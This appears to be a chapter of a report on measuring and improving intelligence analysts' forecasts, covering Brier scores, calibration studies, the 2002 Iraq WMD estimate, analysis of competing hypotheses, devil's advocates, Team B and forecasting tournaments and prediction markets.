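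(1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose an analyst holds ten claims at 90% and six prove true. The score is

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33

If the analyst had held the same claims at 60%, it would have been

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24

The analyst knows the same amount in both cases, but the overconfident version scores worse than answering 50% to every question. Forecasters also get their best expected score by honestly stating the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is p, a forecaster who states f will score p(1 − p) + (f − p)² on average, which is lowest when f equals p. In the example, 0.24 of the score comes from real uncertainty and 0.09 from overconfidence.

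Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The analyst who said 60% ten times was perfectly calibrated but gave no hint of which six claims were true. Telling them apart is called discrimination, and it is close to the ability that McClelland measures as d′. Statisticians therefore split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty of the outcomes − discrimination + miscalibration

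### Canada's forecasts

The largest published test of real intelligence forecasts comes from Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined reports that 15 analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts attached a numerical probability to most of their forecasts in internal versions of the reports, but readers saw only the words. The analysts' manager reviewed how they had classified each judgement. Two experts from outside the division then determined the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

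The reports contained 3,881 judgements, but the researchers could score only 1,514, or 39%. A quarter of the judgements explained events instead of forecasting them, and 15% were conditional, such as "if X happens, then Y is likely". Most of the other unscored judgements used words like "could" or were too imprecise for anyone to tell whether they had come true.

Of the forecasts they scored, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The overall Brier score was

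0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The analysts would have scored 0.240 if they had given every forecast the same well-calibrated probability. Their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones cut that score by about three-quarters, and miscalibration added little back. The miscalibration was mostly underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than they expected. When Mandel and Barnes included the vaguely worded forecasts, treating each as 50%, the score rose only to 0.097. In a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes found much the same pattern in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had made only in words.

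Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the questions may have been easy. Philip Tetlock's earlier research had found political experts overconfident, but many of their forecasts looked five or more years ahead. In the Canadian study, 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were nearly certain and right. A weather forecaster in Phoenix, where the weather rarely changes, will get a better Brier score than an equally skilled one in St. Louis.

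Mandel and Barnes had already considered this explanation. People are usually overconfident about hard questions and less so about easy ones, yet the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts. However, experts rated the difficulty after the events, when surprises can look obvious. Tetlock and Mellers also doubt that the forecasts rated harder were hard by the standard of other studies. A comparison with someone who always predicted no change would help settle the question. For now, the study is good evidence that these analysts knew how far to trust their own short-term forecasts, but much weaker evidence that they could foresee rare or distant events.

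### Quick answers from NATO officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found severe overconfidence among 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries. Friedman surveyed them between 2015 and 2023 at four military education programmes, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. About three-quarters were serving officers. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned current facts, but the officials were at least as overconfident in their 2,546 forecasts.

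Together the officials made 63,130 judgements. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so most would have done better by answering 50% to every question. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

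Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement he showed them. He asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they came to 110%. This is a reason to ask analysts to divide 100% among several explanations. For example, the American analysts who concluded in 2002 that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium could have divided it between that explanation and the correct one, that the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

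A randomly chosen group first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph showing this. That group scored 0.274, while the others scored 0.291. Almost all of the improvement came from less extreme answers. The training is short enough for any agency to adopt, but the trained group still scored worse than 0.25, and Friedman tested them only minutes later, so the effect may not last.

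### Why the two results differ

The Canadian forecasts came from finished reports by specialists, who wrote about regions they knew, usually after consulting colleagues, and had to defend their work to a manager. Friedman's officials came from many professions and had well under a minute for each question. The Canadian analysts could also choose what to forecast and skip what they could not judge, while the officials had to answer the questions they were given.

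Friedman suggests that intelligence organisations may correct their staff's natural overconfidence so strongly that their estimates end up underconfident. That fits the Canadian result, but review does not always have this effect. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found that early US estimates of nuclear proliferation were overconfident even though several agencies had reviewed them. An agency could measure the effect of its own review by recording each analyst's probability before and after it.

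The two studies also imply opposite corrections. Friedman advises officials who feel 90% sure to consider a figure nearer 60%. The correction that best fitted the Canadian forecasts would have turned 75% into 90%, and 90% into certainty. An agency that applied the wrong correction would make its forecasts worse, so it needs to score its own forecasts before adjusting them. Even an agency with good scores would be unwise to round a warning up to certainty, because officials might stop preparing for the alternative.

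### Words or numbers

The British government states probabilities in words because numbers could make judgements seem more precise than they are. Mark Lowenthal, a former US intelligence official who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, has asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance besides greater conviction.

Friedman and colleagues tested this objection with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a verbal phrase would cover, then recalculated the Brier scores. If the objection were right, rounding would not worsen the scores. The table shows how much rounding worsened the score on the median question.

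| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Top 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven terms in ICD 203 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal steps | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| "We assess" or its opposite | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Finer distinctions did contain information, especially those from the best forecasters. But using the current American scale lost little of it, partly because the scale has narrow steps near 0% and 100%, where good forecasters often need them. Agencies would gain much more by giving a probability instead of writing "we assess" or stating a confidence level. Forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results may not apply to estimates that look years ahead.

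The test also assumes that readers interpret each term as the scale defines it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that the Canadian forecasts were substantially less accurate if readers relied on their own understanding of the words. This is a stronger argument for numbers than the rounding loss, and a simple remedy is to print both the term and the number, as in "likely (about 70%)".

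The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency tried something similar in 1976. Its director, Samuel Wilson, thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, so could his analysts. The agency added percentages to some reports, along with letters grading its confidence in the sources, and then surveyed 750 readers. Of the 128 who replied, most liked the percentages but few liked the letters. The agency kept the percentages until at least August 1977. Marchio thinks the practice faded mainly because the officials who had pushed for it left. One analyst who took part also blamed poor training and the failure to track how often the judgements were right. Without that record, nobody could check whether events the agency rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

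### The case against keeping score

US agencies have resisted collecting data on accuracy because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism, according to Friedman. The fear is reasonable, since even when an analyst is perfectly calibrated, 30% of the events forecast at 70% will not happen, and a hostile politician could call each of those forecasts a failure. Agencies can reduce this risk by publishing only office-wide results and showing individual results only to the analyst concerned. Scores can also protect an agency after a notorious mistake by helping its managers tell whether new rules have made analysts better or only more timid.

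A second objection is that keeping score takes too much work. The Canadian division produced about 340 unconditional forecasts a year. If an outside expert needed 15 minutes to establish each outcome, checking a year's forecasts would take about two working weeks, which is little extra work for a team of 15.

Analysts might try to improve their scores by making only safe forecasts or by wording risky ones vaguely. Tying promotions to scores would encourage this, so promotions should not depend on them. Managers can discourage both by choosing some of the questions themselves and reporting the share of forecasts that nobody could score.

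Forecasts are harder to score when a good warning may have prevented the event. If analysts give an invasion a 70% chance and their government deters it, they get a poor Brier score. They can instead forecast what will happen if their government does nothing new, and leave the forecast unscored if it acts. This is fair to the analysts, but it removes some of the most important warnings from their scoring record.

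The Brier score also gives a missed war the same weight as a false alarm of equal size, as Tetlock and Mellers point out. An analyst who was wrong only once, about a world war, could still have an excellent average score. Managers should therefore look at missed threats and false alarms separately and never treat the average as a measure of an office's value.

US agencies already grade their reports against the standards in ICD 203, but those grades do not show whether the conclusions were right. Marcoci and colleagues also found that it took at least three graders to give a dependable result, according to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that agencies adopted many of their rules for good analysis without testing whether the rules improve judgement. Accuracy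 scores would provide that test. Agencies would still need to review analysts' reasoning, because a well-reasoned judgement can turn out wrong by chance.

### Running a scoring programme

For a forecast to be scored, the analyst needs to write it with an event, a date and a way to tell whether the event happened. One Canadian report judged that distrust was almost certain to stop a relationship from "evolving into a stronger alliance". To score that, someone would have to decide what counts as stronger. "The two will not sign a defence agreement by 31 December" would be easier to score.

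The analyst should also record the probability at once, because it is hard to recover a number from prose afterwards. Readers tend to interpret the prose in line with their own opinions. *Too soon to tell*, Mandel's 2019 commentary on one attempt to recover such numbers, notes that the probabilities readers inferred from reports were strongly correlated with their own forecasts.

The Government of Canada's public dataset (2020) for the 2014 study is a good model for the register. It lists each forecast's probability, outcome, time frame, difficulty, importance and Brier score, and the analyst's level of experience. An agency should add the probability before review and a simple comparison, such as how often similar events happened in the past. Someone other than the forecast's author should rate its difficulty before the outcome is clear.

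When a forecast's date arrives, people from outside the office should decide what happened, with two of them judging a sample separately to check that they agree. The manager can then group the forecasts by stated probability and compare each group with the results. If an analyst makes 20 forecasts at 90% and only 16 come true, that is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated analyst would get 16 or fewer about 13% of the time. If an office makes 200 such forecasts and only 160 come true, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Offices can therefore learn from a year or two of results, while most individual analysts will need several years.

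Some forecasts can never be usefully scored because the events they concern are too rare. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a war between two great powers at 1% and another puts it at 3%. Ten years without such a war would be 90% likely if the first analyst were right and 74% likely if the second were, so it would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. The office can score forecasts of related events that happen more often, such as border clashes and troop mobilisations, but skill at forecasting those may not extend to forecasting war.

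It may take years to learn whether a judgement about a foreign government's secret activities was right. The office should leave these judgements open in the register instead of deleting them. A 1985 estimate of the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for instance, could not have been scored until at least 1989, when Pasechnik defected.

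## Testing the reasoning before a judgement is issued

Several methods are meant to expose bad reasoning while a report is still a draft, because scores come too late to stop a mistaken judgement from doing harm. These methods matter most when every analyst shares the same wrong belief, because no colleague will object to it in an ordinary review. The best-documented example of such a shared error is the American estimate of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

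### How the Iraq estimate went wrong

In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, had resumed making chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded the following March, and its search teams found almost none of this. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the presidential WMD Commission's 2005 report, concluded that almost the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

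The analysts had a reasonable starting point. In November 1990, US agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had hidden a large one. From then on, a lack of evidence no longer reassured them. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had started, but six years had passed since the war and they could not be certain that it hadn't.

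Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, obstructed UN inspectors and failed to account for old stocks. The commission blamed analysts for letting their suspicion that he still had banned weapons harden into a presumption, though not for the suspicion itself. They came to require proof that Iraq had no such weapons, and some took contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence failures, told Defense Media Network that analysts thought no rational leader would bear the political consequences of deception unless he had something to hide. He said nobody noticed that they could no longer disprove their own theory.

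Most US intelligence agencies decided that Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They reasoned that the tubes could work in centrifuges and that Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They should have asked which use the tubes fitted better. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which other agencies relied on for knowledge of conventional weapons, also wrongly advised that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets.

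The claim about mobile biological plants came almost entirely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American officers did not interview him until after the war. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because the reports matched what they already believed. People inside the agencies had serious doubts about him before the war, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove weak claims from a speech to the UN. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, one CIA officer told the commission that he had warned the agency's director, George Tenet, by telephone. Tenet did not recall any such warning.

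Readers also had trouble seeing how little evidence there was. The president's daily summary carried a stream of articles about Iraq that seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source. The Defense Intelligence Agency also failed to stop the use of a report from another source it already knew was a fabricator, and that report contributed to both the estimate and Powell's speech.

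Some agencies dissented in part. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear technology, but saw no compelling case that it had a comprehensive weapons programme. The bureau accepted the view of the Energy Department's centrifuge experts that the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium. The Energy Department still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, based on other evidence. The bureau did not object to the main judgements about chemical and biological weapons, so even the best dissenters shared much of the mistaken belief.

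Britain's Butler inquiry found that analysts had over-reacted to their earlier underestimates of Iraq, which allowed worst-case estimates to become the accepted view. It also criticised the Joint Intelligence Committee for repeating a report that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes without saying what kind of weapons it thought the report referred to. The American commission blamed poor collection and analysis, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgements.

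### What better reasoning would have changed

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who led a small team that studied the failure, agreed that the analysis was bad. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), he wrote that analysts had not tested alternative hypotheses and had ignored negative evidence. For example, The New York Times reported in 2004 that relatives of Iraqi scientists had told the CIA before the war that the weapons programmes had ended. But Jervis argued that better methods would have made the analysts less confident without reversing their conclusion, because in 2002 the most plausible explanation of Saddam's behaviour was that he was hiding weapons. In a published exchange of letters with Powers, who had reviewed his book, Jervis warned that blaming the error on politics would lead people to expect too much of future estimates.

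A rough calculation shows how rejecting Curveball's report might have lowered analysts' confidence. Suppose they initially gave a 60% chance that Iraq had an active weapons programme, and thought they were four times as likely to receive such a report if it did than if it did not. Accepting the report would raise the probability to 86%, while rejecting it would leave it at 60%. At 60%, an active programme would still be the best guess, but officials who knew how weak the evidence was would have had a much stronger reason to let the UN inspectors, who returned to Iraq in November 2002, finish their work.

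Jervis is probably right about October 2002. His argument is weaker for March 2003, because by then inspectors had visited many suspected sites without finding stockpiles or a revived nuclear programme. Analysts who had started with less confidence would have found it easier to change their minds.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known method for testing a belief of this kind is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed and presented to a wide readership in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It is a structured analytic technique, meaning a set procedure for laying out and testing an analyst's reasoning. Heuer thought that analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely, find plenty of evidence to support it, and fail to notice that most of that evidence would fit other answers too.

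The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. In the first, a group of analysts with different backgrounds lists every reasonable hypothesis. They should keep any hypothesis that lacks evidence and drop only those that evidence contradicts. For example, before India's nuclear tests of May 1998, US agencies reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer says an analyst about to write "there is no evidence" should first ask whether any would be visible if India were hiding its preparations.

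For Iraq, the list could have included an active weapons programme, a dormant one that Saddam hoped to restart after UN sanctions ended, and a bluff meant to make Iran think he still had weapons. In the second step, the analysts list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but do not. In the third, they build a matrix with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each hypothesis. They work across each row, judging whether the evidence is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis. The ratings below are illustrative.

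| Evidence in October 2002 | Active | Dormant | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq hid a large nuclear programme before 1991 | C | C | C |
| It endured sanctions rather than satisfy inspectors | C | I | C |
| It tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes | C | C | C |
| The tubes matched those in a declared rocket | I | C | C |
| Curveball described working mobile plants | C | I | I |
| Iraq publicly denied having banned weapons | C | C | I |
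| Inconsistent items | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the fourth step, the analysts reconsider the hypotheses and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them. Here they would remove the history of concealment and the attempt to buy the tubes, which were two of the main reasons for believing in an active programme. In the fifth step, they work down each column and try to reject its hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely, so an active programme ranks first.

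In the sixth step, the analysts check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong. If they remove Curveball, each hypothesis has one inconsistent item, so the hypotheses tie. This fits Jervis's argument that better reasoning would have lowered confidence without producing the right answer. The agency also learns which source to check first. In the seventh step, the analysts report how likely all the hypotheses are, and in the eighth they name future events that should change their minds. One such event could have been inspectors finding nothing after several months of free access. If the analysts had added that to the matrix and removed Curveball, the hypothesis of an active programme would have ranked last.

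The technique would not have guaranteed this result. An analyst who was sure that Iraq was lying could have called the rocket a cover story and marked it as consistent with an active programme. The technique also works best when only one hypothesis can be true, and in Iraq more than one was partly true. American investigators concluded after the war that Saddam hoped to restart his programmes eventually and meanwhile wanted Iran to remain unsure about them. Counting inconsistent items gives a weak objection the same weight as a strong one, although Heuer told analysts to treat the count as only a rough guide.

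### What the experiments found

In a test in 2000, Robert Folker, an air force sergeant, found that the technique offered a significant advantage over less formal approaches (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). Later experiments have been much less favourable.

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested 50 British intelligence analysts. The researchers randomly chose half to learn and use the technique, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 traits were in each. If the traits were independent, Bayes' rule gave the most likely tribe a 46% chance.

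| What the analysts did | Used the technique | Used their own approach |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how useful each trait was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether their conclusion depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |

The technique made analysts more careful in some ways, but their answers were no better. The matrix has no place to record how common each tribe was to begin with, which probably explains why so few of its users considered this. Only five of the 25 users followed the instruction to count just the inconsistent evidence, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

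A second analysis of the same experiment looked at the probabilities the analysts gave for the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% among analysts using their own approach and 177% among those using the technique. The technique users' estimates were also slightly less accurate, but both differences could be due to chance. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

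Martha Whitesmith's test was closer to real intelligence work. For *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020), she gave participants a disguised version of the evidence on Iraq's nuclear and biological weapons. They included seven people from British intelligence and 39 university staff and students. Some used the technique as the British government was teaching it to its analysts. The technique had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on whether the order of the evidence influenced people's judgements. But this experiment, too, had less than a 50% chance of detecting a moderate benefit.

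A larger experiment also found no advantage from using the technique. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates whether suspects in graffiti cases belonged to gangs. As in many real cases, the evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. Those who used the technique made no more consistent judgements than those who did not. In an earlier experiment Karvetski and Mandel describe, people using the technique treated two clues that always occurred together as independent, a mistake that makes linked signs seem to confirm each other.

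Dhami and colleagues told the analysts which four tribes to consider, so their experiment could not test whether listing hypotheses is useful. This gap matters because the hardest part of the Iraq problem was thinking of an explanation that nobody was considering. A technique that does not help people weigh known hypotheses might still help them think of new ones. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why the technique should help with messy real problems when it does not help with a tidy one. That is a fair point about the scoring, but it does not show that listing hypotheses is useless.

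For now, agencies have good reason to stop requiring the full procedure. They could keep the list of hypotheses and the check on critical sources, which take little time and would have helped with the analysis of Iraq. Analysts could then give each hypothesis a probability instead of counting inconsistencies.

### Correcting and pooling the probabilities

The researchers improved the British analysts' probabilities much more by adjusting them afterwards. Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses chances of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. Subtracting five points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, which add up to 100%. Such corrections cut the average error in the experiment from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then cut it to nine.

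Part of this improvement came from averaging itself, which removes extreme answers and reduced the error even with random numbers. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not. Most of the reduction in error came from combining the answers of just two or three people, so a small office could use the method. Karvetski and Mandel also summarise an experiment in which pooled judgements were more accurate before participants used analysis of competing hypotheses than after, and the gap widened as the groups grew.

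An office could ask three analysts to write down their probabilities separately before they discuss a question, then correct and average the answers. This would take a few minutes, but averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If all three wrongly believe that Saddam Hussein must be hiding something, their average will contain the same mistake.

### Other techniques

After the September 2001 attacks and the Iraq failure, the 2004 law that created ODNI directed agencies to use alternative analysis, and structured techniques became a standard part of training. In a key assumptions check, analysts list what must be true for their conclusion to hold and ask how they know it. On Iraq, the list would have included the assumption that Saddam would cooperate fully if he had nothing to hide. In a premortem, analysts imagine that their judgement has proved wrong and write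 down the most likely reasons. In a "what if" analysis, they assume that an unlikely event has happened and work out how it could have.

Agencies adopted most of these techniques because they seemed sensible, and few researchers have tested them on analysts. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, such methods can become a "performative" bureaucratic exercise. An analyst who has already reached a conclusion can fill in a form about assumptions without doubting any of them.

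Some simpler methods have better evidence, although mostly from studies of people outside intelligence. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which people were less likely to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. They also cite a training game that reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. Karvetski and Mandel describe a study of intelligence analysts in which only 53% consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated as more probable. After brief training in Bayes' rule, 83% did.

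### Israel's devil's advocates

Another way to challenge a shared belief is to appoint someone to argue against it. A devil's advocate argues against a judgement whether or not he agrees with it. A red team usually plays an adversary and works out what that adversary might do.

Israel has the best-known unit of this kind. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked largely unprepared Israeli forces. Israeli military intelligence had seen the armies gathering but believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had weapons that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Most analysts therefore took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise. In early October, a junior officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on.

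After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its prevailing assessments. The department's officers could choose their own subjects and send their papers directly to senior decision makers. An official inquiry also led Israel to strengthen analysis outside military intelligence, so that one organisation would no longer dominate the national estimate.

The department still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli leaders had believed that Hamas was deterred and that it wanted to avoid a major war. The New York Times reported that Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas attack plan more than a year earlier, but that officers had thought Hamas was incapable of carrying it out. In July 2023, an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan, but a colonel dismissed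 the scenario as imaginary.

Nobody knows how many smaller mistakes the department prevented in 50 years, so the two surprises do not prove that it was useless. But both times, someone who believed in the danger was already warning about it, and a superior stopped or rejected the warning. An appointed critic does not solve that problem. Military intelligence might have gained more from a rule that let junior analysts send serious objections to the department, which could then put them before the country's leaders.

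There is also some evidence that sincere disagreement works better than assigned disagreement. Jervis cites a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, which found that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than one who played devil's advocate. He also notes that Israeli intelligence had used a red team but found its arguments unpersuasive. Israeli intelligence may have failed to listen, but a correct argument without strong evidence can seem weak even to fair-minded listeners.

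### Team B

Organised dissent can also replace one bias with another. In 1976, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts use secret intelligence to write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was called Team B. Its members had reason to complain, since American estimates in the 1960s had been too low on how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. They also argued that CIA analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

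But Team B overstated several Soviet capabilities. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that they might have deployed one. The Iraq analysts later made the same mistake of treating missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

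The panel's membership made such errors likely. The organisers had chosen people who already thought that the CIA underestimated the Soviet threat, and no third team argued that the CIA overestimated it. The panel's conclusions leaked to the press before Jimmy Carter took office as president, which turned a review of evidence into a public political fight. The conclusions also influenced officials. *Breaking the ONE* (Kraus, 2022) recounts that one of President Ford's last National Security Council meetings discussed the shortcomings that Team B had alleged, and that the intelligence agencies considered a new method that would pay more attention to Soviet "grand strategy".

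### When dissent helps

An objection is informative only if critics object more often to wrong judgements than to right ones. Suppose 10% of an agency's important judgements are wrong. A critic who must oppose every judgement gives readers no reason to doubt one more than another. If the critic can choose, and objects to 60% of the wrong judgements and 15% of the right ones, an objection raises the chance that a judgement is wrong from 10% to 31%. If the critic stays silent, the chance falls to about 5%. A permanent devil's advocate should therefore be free to agree, and should say how strongly he believes each objection.

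Critics also need to see the original reports. If they read only the finished assessment, they may never learn that several claims came from Curveball. They should start their review before the agency commits to a judgement, because managers will find it much harder to withdraw one they have already given to the president.

Choosing the critics is harder. An agency could look for people who have disagreed with each other and with its own analysts, and ask them to check whether a judgement overstates or understates the danger. Israel needed critics to argue that the danger was greater than it seemed before October 1973, and the United States needed them to argue that it was smaller in 2002. Critics should also give probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, so that the agency can compare their Brier scores with those of its own analysts. Team B's forecast of Soviet bombers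 was clear enough to check, unlike its claim about submarine detection.

Finally, the critics and the original analysts should agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. For the aluminium tubes, that evidence could have come from a close examination of Iraq's rocket factory, which UN inspectors were able to visit before the war.

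## Adding forecasting groups, statistical models and AI systems

The US government has tried averaging probabilities from thousands of people, as an agency might do with a few analysts. Researchers have also built statistical models and AI systems that make forecasts on their own. An agency can use any of these as a second opinion, but their reputations are based mostly on questions that can be settled within a year or two, and many dangers from new technology take longer to emerge.

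### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five research groups recruited volunteers and combined their answers into daily probabilities for hundreds of world events, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. IARPA compared the groups by Brier score. After two years, the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock helped lead, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

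*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. The volunteers were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and those who had training and worked in teams by 1 point. The NATO officials in Friedman's survey did far worse, but the volunteers could look things up, revise their forecasts and learn how earlier questions had turned out.

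The training took about an hour and taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. Teams met only online, sharing forecasts and comments. After each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, into their own teams. It combined everyone's forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with better records.

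| Method | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Training | Brier scores 6 to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers |
| Teams | 23% more accurate than people working alone, in the first year |
| Selection | Superforecaster teams 15 to 30% more accurate than the project's prediction markets |
| All methods together | 60% more accurate than a control group's average in the first year, 78% in the second |

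The training figure comes from a 2016 paper by Welton Chang and colleagues, and the others come from *Superforecasting* (2015), a book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. The gains cannot be added together because each row has a different comparison group.

Some of the top 2% of forecasters in any year were lucky, but about 70% of these superforecasters kept their status the following year, far more than chance would allow. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary volunteers looking 60 days ahead.

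The way the project combined forecasts also mattered, because a simple average is often too cautious. Suppose three people each put the chance of a coup at 70%, and each has different evidence. Someone who knew all of it would be more than 70% sure. The project therefore pushed its averages away from 50%. One formula for doing this is p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into

0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%

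If all three people had read the same newspaper article, 70% would have been about right, so the size of the correction depends on how much their evidence overlaps. An agency can estimate this only from its own past forecasts.

*How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that volunteers using only public sources outperformed intelligence analysts on the same questions. Horowitz worked on the volunteer forecasting project. The claim is probably true of the final combined forecasts, but it is weaker evidence of the volunteers' skill than it seems. In a 2022 review, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin pointed out that the analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, and that the project's own prediction market performed only about as well as the analysts' market. Much of the volunteers' lead came from a better way of combining forecasts,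 which an agency could copy without replacing any of its analysts.

### A prediction market inside the agencies

The analysts' prediction market opened in 2010 on a classified network. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a share that pays 100 and trades at 30 implies a 30% chance.

Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared this market with ordinary intelligence reports on 99 questions. The reports seldom gave numbers, so five analysts who had not written them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. The market was more accurate, which Stastny and Lehner attributed to the wisdom of crowds.

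The five readers had also recorded their own forecasts before and after reading. David Mandel reanalysed all of these scores in his 2019 reply, *Too soon to tell*.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Probability that readers inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' own forecast at the end | 0.150 |

Analysts working alone did about as well as the market, so the comparison does not show that crowds beat analysts. The reports may have scored badly because turning a whole report into one number is hard. The readers' scores ranged from 0.145 for the best to 0.362 for the worst, and the better forecasters inferred more accurate probabilities from the reports. With five other readers, the same reports could have scored much better or much worse.

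In the last row, the readers improved after studying the reports, so the reports may have been useful. But the readers had also seen newer information by then, and their lead over the market could be due to chance.

Traders also had the advantage of choosing their questions, updating when they liked and learning their scores, while analysts writing reports usually answer whatever an official asks, by a deadline. Mandel proposed a fairer test, in which analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions as the market. Some would give their judgments in words and others in numbers, so that researchers could separate the effect of the crowd from the effect of stating a numerical probability. Such a trial would cost little, but surprisingly, no agency has published one.

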